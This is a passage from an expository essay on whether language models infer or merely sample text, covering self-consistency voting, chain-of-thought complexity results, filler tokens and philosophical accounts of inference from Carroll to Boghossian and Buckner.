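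Even if each of the larger table's 10⁴⁵ entries took up only one bit, at a density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the table would be about as big as the Sun. Shieber calculates that if only the laws of physics limited such a machine, with one bit stored in every Planck volume (a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres), it could keep up a conversation for about 27 seconds. A larger store would not help, because signals from its outer parts would arrive too late.

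Block had expected this objection and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough for Block's purpose, which was to refute the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible answers. Levesque and Shieber ask what people can conclude about a machine that actually exists, and on this question they have the better argument. If such a machine correctly answers problems drawn from a large enough range, it cannot be looking up every answer. Millière and Buckner likewise say that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind, because the models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise.

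A system could still rely on stored answers without storing the whole table. Block also considered a hybrid that stores a modest number of conversations and uses a bag of tricks for everything else. A hybrid for word problems might store a few thousand story patterns and, for each, a rule of thumb such as "add if the text has the word 'more'". It would fit on a laptop and get many problems right. People who write tests also tend to write problems like those they have seen, rather than drawing them at random from 10⁴⁵ texts, and the people who wrote the training text did the same. A good score on familiar kinds of problem is therefore compatible with a good deal of storage and guesswork.

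Levesque's pamphlet also shows that genuine calculation can use stored answers. Its procedure for adding twenty long numbers relies on a table of 100 sums, much as most people rely on multiplication tables they learned by heart. Finding memorised pieces inside a language model would therefore not show that it cannot reason. Its ability to reason depends on whether it combines those pieces by a procedure that also works for new problems.

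### What the weak statistical account implies

The term "statistical account" covers two claims. The weak account is that a model's outputs are samples from a learned conditional distribution over text. The strong account adds that a model succeeds only to the extent that a problem and its solution resemble the training text. Critics often infer the strong account from the weak one, which is the redescription fallacy.

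The weak account gives a user no assurance that a conclusion follows from its premises, however confident the wording. It also means that two runs of a model on the same problem can disagree, unless the program removes the random choice. It gives some reason to expect errors from a base model where a familiar phrase would give the wrong conclusion, because training rewarded the model for matching text and not for being right.

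None of this limits how the model arrives at its probabilities. Apart from the word "learned", the weak account fits both the random theorem prover, which applies rules of inference, and Block's table, which only looks up strings. Each draws its next line at random from probabilities that depend on the text so far. The logical account, on which models follow an argument's form, is therefore compatible with the weak account and conflicts only with the strong one. Shanahan's remark that models reason correctly by mimicking well-formed arguments comes close to the strong account, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that models predict text.

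## How sampled steps can carry out an inference

Statisticians often carry out an inference by sampling. For example, a program can estimate the probability of rain given a wet street, which exact calculation put at about 0.81, by simulating 1,000 nights. For each night it draws rain with a probability of 0.3, then a wet street with a probability of 1 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't. It discards the nights on which the street stayed dry. On average this leaves 300 rainy nights and 70 nights without rain, and 300 out of 370 is about 0.81. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning one that estimates a quantity from random draws. Statisticians rely on such methods when the exact calculation would take too long.

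Every step of this program is a random draw, yet the program infers a probable cause from evidence. Its answer is only as accurate as the probabilities it draws from. If rain fell on half of all nights, the correct figure would be 0.91, but simulating more nights would still bring the program's answer closer to 0.81.

### The sum over chains

When a model answers with a chain of thought, the program also draws in two stages, first a chain and then an answer. Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, treat the question q, the chain z and the answer a as variables in one probabilistic model. The probability of an answer is then

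P(a | q) = Σ P(z | q) × P(a | q, z)

where the sign Σ means adding up over all possible chains z. Each term is the probability that the model writes a certain chain, multiplied by the probability that it then gives the answer a.

Suppose Ana has 4 boxes of 3 pencils each and 2 loose pencils, and the question is how many pencils she has. To keep the sum over chains short, suppose also that the model can write only three chains, and that each chain determines the answer.

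| Chain | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 2 = 6, and 6 × 3 = 18 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 4 × 3 = 12, and 12 + 2 = 14 | 0.35 | 14 |
| 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 | 0.25 | 14 |

The most likely chain has a probability of 0.40 and gives the wrong answer, 18. The right answer, 14, is more likely overall because two chains lead to it, with a combined probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Greedy decoding gives 18 because it starts with "4", which has a probability of 0.75, and continues with "+", which then has a probability of 0.53 against 0.47 for "×". The third chain supports 14 but doesn't affect these choices.

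Nobody can sum the probability of an answer over all possible chains of realistic length, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10²³⁵ different chains of 50 tokens. Dohan and colleagues note that the usual shortcut was to search for one likely chain and ignore the others. Sampling gives a better approximation. The model computes only the probability of each token before drawing it, but random draws can estimate the probability of an answer across all chains.

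Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) turned this into a method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The program samples many chains for the same question, ignores the steps and returns the most common final answer. The share of chains that end in a given answer is a Monte Carlo estimate of that answer's probability. In the pencil example, a single chain gives the right answer 60% of the time. The majority answer is right about 75% of the time with 11 chains and about 98% of the time with 101.

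Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question. On GSM8K, the set of word problems that Wei and colleagues had used, PaLM's score rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, with no change to the model, prompt or training. Much of PaLM's ability on these problems was therefore already in its distribution over answers, but greedy decoding did not reveal it. UL2, a much smaller model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

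Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its chain, which lowered PaLM's score to 59.9%. Judging by the sum over chains, the score probably fell because likely chains are already sampled more often, so weighting them by probability counts that probability twice. Long chains can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, in which case one or two of them decide the vote. When they corrected for length by using the average probability per token, the weights were almost equal and the score went back up to 74.1%.

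Wang and colleagues sampled PaLM at a temperature of 0.7 and from only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so strictly speaking, the vote did not estimate the sum for the model's own distribution. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) explains that an answer's vote share approaches its probability at the sampling temperature used. Voting also differs from power sampling, which favours individually likely chains. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that an answer can win a vote through many chains, none of which dominates.

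### When voting fails

With enough samples, a majority vote finds the answer the model is most likely to produce. If that answer is wrong, voting is less accurate than a single chain. For example, if the probabilities in the pencil example were swapped, so that the correct answer, 14, had probability 0.40 and 18 had 0.60, one chain would be right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 11 chains about 25% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 chains only about 2% of the time.

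Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate the two sources of error. Let p be the model's probability for an answer, n the number of sampled chains, and c a number that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The expected squared difference between the answer's vote share and c is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

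The first term is the sampling error, which shrinks as n grows, and the second is the model's error, which does not depend on n. For the correct answer 14 in the original example, p is 0.60, so the first term falls from 0.24 with one chain to 0.006 with 40, while the second remains at 0.16. The vote still succeeds because the correct answer only needs more votes than any other answer.

Voting among sampled chains often does not help on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, drawing at least 64 chains per question. A vote among 64 chains was less likely to be right than a single chain on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen, because a few questions gained a great deal, one of them 66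 percentage points. Even on the questions where Llama's chains agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time. Neither model did much better than guessing on this test, so the results show how voting fails but are weak evidence of how often it fails with stronger models.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct chains tend to agree, whereas mistakes lead to various wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this assumption on Qwen3, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Because the parameters are the same in both modes, any difference comes from writing the chain. On a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same question matched 30% of the time without the chain and 49% with it. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across five tests and two model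 sizes.

Agreement is therefore weaker evidence of correctness when a model reasons at length. But the model also made fewer mistakes when it did so. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of problems it got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. On the mathematics problems, voting among eight answers achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement in accuracy, with or without chain of thought.

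### Why steps improve a prediction

Voting improves on a single chain, but it doesn't explain why a chain improves on an immediate answer. Writing steps adds no evidence about the problem. If a model's immediate estimate of P(a | q) equalled the sum over its chains, sampling a chain and then an answer would produce each answer exactly as often as sampling the answer immediately. So steps can help only where the immediate estimate is worse than the sum. This could happen for at least two reasons. The training text may contain the separate links between question and answer but rarely the question and answer together, or the network may be unable to do enough computation before its first token.

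*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) studies the first reason, using the climate of France's capital as an example. An encyclopedia article about France names Paris as the capital, and the article about Paris describes its climate, but the article about France usually does not mention the climate of Paris. A model trained on such text gets many examples that pair France with Paris or Paris with its climate, but few that pair France with the climate of Paris.

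A case with numbers shows what the intermediate step does. Let A be heavy rain in the hills, B a high river, and C the closing of a ford downstream. Weather reports mention A and B together, and traffic reports mention B and C together, but no text mentions both A and C. After heavy rain the river is high with a probability of 0.9. A high river closes the ford with a probability of 0.8, and at other times the ford is closed with a probability of 0.3. If the rain affects the ford only through the river, then

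P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

This is the sum over chains, with "the river is high" and "the river is not high" as the only two chains. A program can carry it out without arithmetic by drawing the state of the river given the rain, adding that to the text, and then drawing the state of the ford given the river. Over many runs, the ford is closed in 75%. Without the river step, the model has no examples of A and C together, and might instead use how often the ford closes in general. If the river is high on 26% of all days, that frequency would be 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.43.

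Prystawski and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple version of this situation, in which variables form a line, each depends only on the one before, and a learner sees only neighbouring pairs. The learner fits the data but is also pulled towards giving all values equal probability. For two neighbours, its estimate is a mixture of the true probability and an even guess. For two variables that never appeared together, it has no data to counteract the pull, so its direct estimate is an even guess. Going through the variables in between always gives a smaller error on average. If the estimate for each link is 90% true probability and 10% even guess, an estimate through two links is 81% true probability, and its error is 19% of the direct estimate's. The advantage shrinks with distance, but even through ten links the error is 65% of the direct estimate's.

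The proof assumes an ideal learner and a certain symmetry in the true probabilities, so the researchers also tested transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1 and 100 random links between them. Each training text listed values for variables from one small neighbourhood of linked variables, in lines such as "X17=0". The researchers kept the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing in the same text. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million texts from each world, then asked it for the probability of one variable in a held-out pair given the other.

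The model answered either directly or after writing values for other variables, with the results averaged over ten samples. Writing other variables first gave clearly more accurate probabilities, and it worked about as well when the model chose the variables as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help. Writing other variables first also had little benefit when each training text covered nearly the whole world. It had little benefit when the texts grouped variables that barely influenced each other, because the model then had no reliable links to combine.

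Going through other variables gave larger errors than answering directly when only one or two samples were averaged, because each sample fixes one value for each intermediate variable. In the ford example, a single sample would give 0.8 or 0.3, and only the average over many samples comes to 0.75. A model that used local texts and intermediate steps also needed less training, reaching its best accuracy after about 200 million tokens. A model that answered directly took about 650 million to do as well, even though its training texts covered nearly everything, including the pairs in the test.

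These models were tiny and their worlds contained only two-valued variables, but the experiment shows a network combining familiar links into a correct estimate for a pair it had never seen together. Deduction is the limiting case of the same calculation. If A makes B certain and B makes C certain, the sum gives P(C | A) = 1, which is the pattern of the argument about Gilfred the squirgle. When the links are less than certain, the conclusion is weaker than either of them. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, gives the example of two learned rules that are each 90% accurate. Their combination might come with a guarantee of 80%, because the errors can add up to at most 20%, whether or not they are independent. Valiant adds that current language models offer no such guarantee for the content of what they write, and proposes recoding their training text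 to provide one.

Prystawski and colleagues regard their findings as most relevant to prompts without worked examples. *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) offers a statistical account of prompts with them. It assumes that every text comes from a hidden context, such as arithmetic or computer code, which the model must infer from the prompt. With N worked examples from the right context, the model's probability for a chain differs from the chain's probability in real text from that context by at most ρᴺ, where ρ is a number below 1 that depends on how ambiguous the examples are. If ρ were 0.5, eight examples would reduce the difference to at most 0.4 percentage points. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the distribution of text almost perfectly. It also compares the model's chains with what people write, so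 it supports their correctness only as far as people write correct ones.

### What written steps add to computation

The second reason for steps applies even to a model with perfect training data. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. It can process all the tokens of a text in parallel within a layer, but the layers run one after another. Some problems need a long series of operations, each of which depends on the result of the last. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a text gives a thousand instructions for rearranging them. The obvious method is to follow the instructions in order, but a network with a hundred layers cannot do that before it writes its first token. It can do so if it writes down the new order after every instruction, because each line then depends only on the previous line and one instruction. *Chain of Thought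 Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) states that, in general, the number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can perform in series without written steps, and that T written steps raise this limit to T.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what idealised transformers can do with different numbers of steps, expressed as functions of the input length n.

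| Number of written steps | What an idealised transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems within a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log n | Slightly more at best; it still cannot tell in general whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| In proportion to n | Follow any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and has a fixed number of possible states |
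| A power of n, such as n² or n³ | Solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

The five cups can be described as a finite-state machine with 120 states, one for each order. The claim that a transformer without steps cannot follow every finite-state machine depends on the assumption that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. Complexity theorists generally believed this when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. The limits on what a transformer can do with about log n steps depend on similar assumptions.

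Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records what the machine did at one step, and the transformer reconstructs the contents of the tape from the earlier tokens, so the text serves as the machine's memory.

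With a polynomial number of written steps, a transformer becomes able to decide whether a set of Horn clauses is consistent. A typical Horn clause is a rule with any number of conditions and a single conclusion, such as "if it is a squirgle and it is awake, then it is splonky". A program can solve the problem by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows, and a transformer that writes out its steps can do the same. A next-token predictor can therefore carry out a deductive procedure, at least if someone sets its parameters by hand.

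Transformers can solve more problems as the number of steps they are allowed continues to grow. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n, and that the same holds for larger numbers of steps. The proof builds on a 1965 theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Transformers and Turing machines can imitate each other with a limited increase in steps. So if a large increase in written steps never helped a transformer, a large increase in time would never help a Turing machine, which contradicts the theorem. Le and colleagues refined this argument to cover small increases. Unlike some of Merrill and Sabharwal's results, theirs does not depend on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

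In these theorems, the idealised transformer chooses each token deterministically, as in greedy decoding. The extra power comes from feeding each output back in as input, whereas random draws are useful for estimating the sum over chains. The feedback does not have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which run their layers repeatedly on their own internal numbers and can match the deterministic computations of a written chain using as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

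The theorems establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. They also allow the network's numerical precision to grow with the length of the text, and some need small changes to the standard design. They suggest that a trained model's written steps could carry out an inference, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Filler tokens

If written steps helped only by adding computation, meaningless tokens might work as well. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots did little to help the models of 2022. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use dots under certain conditions.

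"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes a small transformer trained from scratch on an artificial task. The model received a list of up to 12 short groups of digits and had to say whether any three of them added up to a multiple of 10 in every position. A list of 12 has 220 combinations of three. The model failed on many of the longer lists when it had to answer immediately, but solved almost all of them when a row of dots came before the answer.

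Dots help in a different way from written steps. A written result makes what the last layer has computed available to the first layer at the next token. A dot cannot do this, because it is the same token whatever the network has computed. But each dot gives the network another position at which to calculate, so the network can test many combinations at the same time, which suits problems with many independent checks. Dots would not help with the cups if the difficulty lies in the length of the series, and in theory a transformer with dots remains within TC⁰.

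The model learned to use the dots only when its training also included examples with the working written out, and that working had to consist of separate checks that a network can do in parallel. Working in which later steps built on earlier results did not teach the model to use the dots. Ordinary text mostly contains working that builds on earlier results, which may be why the large models of the time gained nothing from filler. The experiment shows that a model's hidden computation can differ from the tokens it writes, which matters for whether trained models get their answers from their written steps.

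### Sampling in human thought

Some cognitive scientists think that people reason by sampling too. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater made the case in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016). Many experiments on perception, movement and language suggest that people combine evidence roughly as Bayesian statistics recommends, yet people do badly on simple questions about probability. Sanborn and Chater's explanation is that the brain draws samples from its model of the world and judges by what comes up, without calculating with probabilities at all. Its judgements would obey the laws of probability if it drew unlimited samples, but with only a few it makes systematic errors. Sanborn and Chater argue that these include well-known ones, such as rating two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

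On this account, someone who hears about heavy rain in the hills might imagine the river and the ford four times. If the ford has a 0.75 probability of being closed each time, it will be closed all four times about 32% of the time, and the person may then feel sure of a closure that is only likely. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) similarly describes inference as computing, or sampling from, a distribution over answers to a question, given a model of the world and some evidence. Researchers have used models of this type to describe a wide range of human inferences.

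The evidence for sampling in the brain is indirect and consists largely of showing that a sampler would make the errors that people make. But if the proposal is even partly right, a system that samples may still reason. In the accounts of human thought, people sample possible states of the world, such as a river in flood, while a language model samples pieces of text. The sentence "the river is high" can still play the same part in the calculation as an imagined river, provided that the probabilities the model attaches to it match how rivers and fords behave. Prystawski and colleagues' transformers learned such probabilities from text alone when the texts grouped variables that influenced each other, but did not learn them reliably otherwise.

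## What philosophers require for inference, and whether models meet it

A transformer that uses heavy rain to predict a high river, and the high river to predict a closed ford, has calculated the right probability. Whether it has also inferred that the ford is probably closed depends on what inference requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some requirements concern how one thought produces another, and a network could in principle meet them. Others concern belief or responsibility, which are less relevant to the dispute between the statistical and logical accounts.

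### Implication and inference

Suppose a prompt reads, "On Sundays the harbour is closed. When the harbour is closed, the ferry does not run. Today is Sunday. Does the ferry run today?" A model answers with a chain of thought, "Today is Sunday, so the harbour is closed. The harbour is closed, so the ferry does not run." Both steps have the form of modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q).

The premises imply the answer, and would do so even if nobody had ever thought about ferries, because implication is a relation among propositions. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, argues that reasoning, by contrast, is a procedure by which people revise their beliefs. Modus ponens guarantees that Q is true if the premises are, but it doesn't require anyone to believe Q. Suppose someone believes all three statements about the harbour and then sees the ferry leave, full of passengers. The statements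 still imply that the ferry isn't running, but the person should give up one of them rather than accept that conclusion.

Harman adds that many implications are not worth drawing. "Today is Sunday" implies "today is Sunday or the moon is made of cheese", and a mind with limited memory should not fill it with such beliefs. Accepting every implication can also lead to improbable beliefs, because a conclusion that rests on several uncertain beliefs can be less likely to be true than any one of them. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, likewise uses "inference" for a process that starts with some beliefs and ends by adding new ones or giving up old ones.

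The theorem prover that picks its steps at random shows how much implication and inference can differ. Every line it writes follows, but it never drops a premise, and it is as likely to write a pointless consequence as a useful one. A model can do better by favouring relevant steps and retracting lines it has already written. Still, checking a chain of thought for validity tests only its implications. The chain records an inference in Harman's sense only if something in the model works like acceptance, and the steps change what the model accepts.

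### Carroll's tortoise and rules in a prompt

If accepting the premises doesn't lead a reasoner to the conclusion, accepting the rule as another premise may not either. Lewis Carroll showed this in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue that Harman retells. In a version with a harbour in place of Carroll's own example, the tortoise accepts A, that today is Sunday, and B, that if today is Sunday the harbour is closed. It refuses to accept Z, that the harbour is closed. Achilles gets it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, then Z is true, but it still refuses Z. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are true, then Z is true, and the tortoise accepts that as well. The list can grow forever without the tortoise ever accepting Z.

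*Logic, Language, and Calculus* (2020) attributes the problem to a confusion of two levels. A rule of inference permits a reasoner to detach the conclusion and assert it separately, whereas a conditional such as C is another statement that contains Z without asserting it. Harman thinks that even a rule won't help if accepting it only means agreeing to it. The tortoise could agree to "From A and B, infer Z" as readily as it agreed to C and still not infer Z, because it lacks a disposition to draw the conclusion. Harman notes that this is true of all rules, not just logical ones.

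The same difficulty applies to rules in a prompt. A user can type "From 'if P then Q' and 'P', always infer 'Q'" above the question about the ferry, but this only adds text to the context window, with the same standing as the statements about the harbour. If the model then answers correctly, something in the network has used the sentence. That can't be another sentence in the prompt, or the tortoise's list would start again. *Beyond Instruction Following* (2024), which describes a test of how well models follow rules in a prompt, accordingly treats triggering the relevant rule, applying it and executing it as different abilities. A model might pick out "On Sundays the harbour is closed" as the relevant rule and still fail to conclude anything from it.

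Carroll's story gives no reason to think that models can't infer, since people also can't follow a written rule without already having some unwritten way of using it. Instructions can steer a model towards a rule, but the story implies that whether the model follows it depends on what the network does with the text.

### Boghossian's taking condition

Philosophers differ on what inference requires, and Boghossian's account is the most demanding. Under his Taking Condition, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of this. Smithies quotes the condition in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* in order to reject it. Boghossian illustrates what the condition rules out with a depressive who, on thinking "I am having so much fun", always goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The content of the first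 thought causes the second, but the fun is not the person's reason for believing in the suffering.

The condition seems to bring back the tortoise's regress. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is another belief, the thinker needs a further inference to get from that belief to the conclusion. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, replies that a general state of mind can guide what people do without any inference in between. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left simply does so. A similar worry arises about how the thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion, and Boghossian answers it by appealing to intuition. It just strikes the thinker that whenever such premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. In quick, everyday inferences, he says, the taking is tacit, and a sign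 of it is that the thinker could always put "so" or "therefore" before the conclusion.

The chain of thought about the ferry contains "so" twice. In a person, that would be decent evidence of taking the premises to support the conclusion. It is much weaker evidence in a model, because "so" is a likely word in those positions and Block's lookup table would print it too. The model would come closer to meeting the taking condition if an internal state registered that the premises support the conclusion and caused the conclusion to appear.

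Boghossian holds that inference, in the sense that matters to the theory of knowledge, must be something we can hold the thinker responsible for. He dismisses "machine inferences" because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, only at best their designers, builders or users. He says openly that he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. But the stipulation excludes a flawless theorem prover as well as a chatbot, so a model's failure to meet it doesn't show whether the model follows the form of an argument.

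Other philosophers think the condition is too strong for people as well. Wright (2012) recommends dropping it. Smithies argues that takings can't plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we get by inference. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* proposes a weaker condition, a feeling that the conclusion follows. This feeling monitors the process without being a belief about it. On that proposal, a model would need some internal signal of whether a step is sound, and the signal would have to affect what the model writes next.

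### Rules built into the architecture

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, drop both responsibility and explicit taking. They say that the move from one mental state to another is an inference if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states are discursive, meaning that they consist of parts in a definite arrangement, as a sentence does and a photograph doesn't.
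2. The system has a rule built into its architecture, and the two states fit the rule because of their structure, whatever they are about (apart from logical words such as "if" and "not").
3. No other factor is responsible for the move.

A system has a rule built in if, whenever a state occurs that fits the "if" part of the rule, the system goes on to produce a state that fits the "then" part, other things being equal. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, which is how Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum avoid Lewis Carroll's regress, in which each rule must be added as a premise and using that premise requires a further rule.

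They contrast this with association, in which one thought brings on another regardless of logic. They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012) that shows the difference in people. Participants saw a statement of the form "if P then Q" for two and a half seconds and then P for a twentieth of a second, masked so that they weren't aware of it. This made Q easier to process, but when the hidden item was Q instead, P did not become easier to process. A mere association should have worked in both directions, whereas modus ponens goes only from P to Q.

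On this account, the model infers that the harbour is closed only if it reaches that conclusion because the prompt has the form "if P then Q; P". If "Sunday" merely tends to prompt "closed", the step is an association, even though the text is identical. A fixed routine that always goes from "Sunday" to "closed" wouldn't count either, because it is a rule about Sundays and not a logical rule. Reverberi's design suggests a comparison in which "The harbour is closed" replaces "Today is Sunday" in the prompt, to test whether the model then concludes that today is Sunday. Judging whether the model meets the other requirement, that its internal states have sentence-like structure, depends partly on evidence of variable binding inside the network.

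Mistakes alone would not show that a model lacks the rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind can have a rule and break it most of the time, if the failures are performance errors, meaning errors caused by interference from another system or from a lower level, such as a blow to the head. If the network gives "closed" a probability of 0.99 and the sampling program picks "open", the mistake would fairly count as a performance error, because it arises outside the network's own transition. A mistake is harder to classify this way when the network itself favours the wrong word because of a familiar phrase. Without an independent way of identifying performance errors, a defender of the logical account could explain away any failure.

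### Buckner's similarity judgements

The philosopher Cameron Buckner rejects a sharp division between inference and association. He wants an account that covers infants and animals, which cannot state rules in language. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), Buckner treats inference as a refined kind of association, in which a thinker judges that the present case belongs to a type because it resembles earlier cases. His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions normally avoid giraffes, which can kick them to death, but these lions have learned that giraffes can get stuck in sandy riverbeds, and they hunt them there. Buckner mainly discusses the choice of actions, but Gottlieb and colleagues assume, as he does, that a similar account works for beliefs.

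The ferry model could pass this test quite easily. It would have to treat the prompt as one of many familiar cases in which a closure stops a service, but it would not need a rule that also works for made-up words like "squirgles". It would have to do this flexibly, so that "Sunday" counts in favour of "closed" in this prompt and in favour of "open" in a prompt about a Sunday market.

This makes Buckner's account a poor guide to the main dispute. A model could meet its requirements for inference even if the strong statistical account is right and the model succeeds only on problems that resemble its training text. Saying that a model "infers" in Buckner's sense is a reasonable claim about how it generalises, but it does not imply that the model follows the form of an argument regardless of its content.

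### Stoljar and Zhang's argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that a model does not think at all, and therefore does not infer. They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. As Gottlieb and colleagues set it out, the argument is short:

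1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The argument for the first premise is that thinkers are generally rational. Stoljar and Zhang say that if none of a system's supposed beliefs ever supported any other, it would be better to conclude that it wasn't thinking than that it was thinking very badly. The second premise depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. The model would start from facts about words, such as how often "closed" follows certain other words, and draw conclusions about harbours. But facts about the word "closed" are no evidence that a harbour is closed. The inferences might be correct if the conclusions were also about words, but then they wouldn't be about harbours.

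Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise. They argue that anything irrational makes incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is thinking, so anything irrational thinks. They note that a teacher who finds a bad inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. They also check that bad inferences count as inferences on all three accounts above.

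This reply is not decisive, because "every thinker is rational" and "everything irrational thinks" are consistent as long as nothing is completely irrational. Stoljar and Zhang could accept both and say that a language model, like a rock, is neither rational nor irrational. To refute them, Gottlieb and colleagues need a system that makes inferences but gets nearly all of them wrong. The pupil is not such a case, because we recognise the pupil's bad inference against a background of good ones.

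The second premise seems easier to dispute. In the ferry example, the prompt contains three statements about a harbour that together entail the answer. It would be the redescription fallacy to conclude from the model's training that its real starting points are facts about word frequencies.

### The argument that models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if models have thoughts at all, the transitions between them are purely associative rather than inferential. They identify an association by what can change it. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell even after learning that the real cause was poison. Reasons don't weaken the association; only conditioning does. In extinction, a dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings hears the bell many times without getting food, until it stops salivating. In counterconditioning,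 the animal comes to connect the old stimulus or behaviour with something of the opposite value, such as a shock for leaving the yard. Inferences, however, respond to reasons. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone who learns that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had made them look yellow. Without any retraining, that person stops inferring from the fact that something is a banana that it is yellow.

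The argument then goes as follows:

1. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, and rational intervention can't, the transition is probably associative.
2. Extinction and counterconditioning are the only ways to change a language model's transitions directly, and rational intervention is not.
3. So a language model's transitions, if it has any, are probably associative.

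Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by going through the ways to change a model's behavior. One is further training on text. They imagine a model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always follows "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link fades, which is extinction. Another is training on human ratings. A model that answers "that's a stupid question" gets low scores and stops saying it, which they regard as counterconditioning, with the score in the role of the shock. Changing the temperature also alters the output, but they say it doesn't act on any particular transition, and they compare it to putting electrodes in someone's brain.

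The remaining case is chatting, which Gottlieb and colleagues admit is the hardest. If a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model will stop calling it the capital of Texas. If a user gives it the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, it will match 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues concede that these responses don't look much like associative learning. They set them aside because the weights, the parameters that training adjusts, stay frozen during a chat. They argue that a rational intervention has to give the thinker a reason it acts on, and that a thinker can act on a consideration only if it believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights. Since chatting doesn't change the weights, nothing a user types can become a belief, or therefore a reason on which the model acts.

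### Whether a model's beliefs are only in its weights

The argument is weakest in its claim about where a model's beliefs are. Standing beliefs, such as that Paris is in France, are plausibly in the weights, but something else in the system might also function as a belief. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs. A person with severe amnesia who learns that the harbour is closed can infer that there is no point in walking to the ferry, even if they will have forgotten the closure in ten minutes. When a model is given the sentence "Today is Sunday", the sentence stays in its context, and the network computes internal numbers from it that affect every later token. If those numbers carry the information and produce the answer, they function much like a belief for the length of the conversation.

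Inference doesn't always require belief. Boghossian defines theoretical inference as a movement between beliefs or suppositions. A mathematician who assumes there is a largest prime in order to derive a contradiction draws inferences from a statement she believes to be false. A model could likewise treat the text of a prompt as a supposition.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account would also lead one to expect frozen weights, because on their view learning new facts does not alter a rule in the architecture. The person who learns the truth about bananas loses the belief that bananas are yellow but keeps modus ponens. In a model, the weights could hold the rule while the context holds the statements to which it applies. The random theorem prover works this way, since its program never changes and new premises go on the notepad. Those premises still seem to play a part in its reasoning, even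 though they are not in the program.

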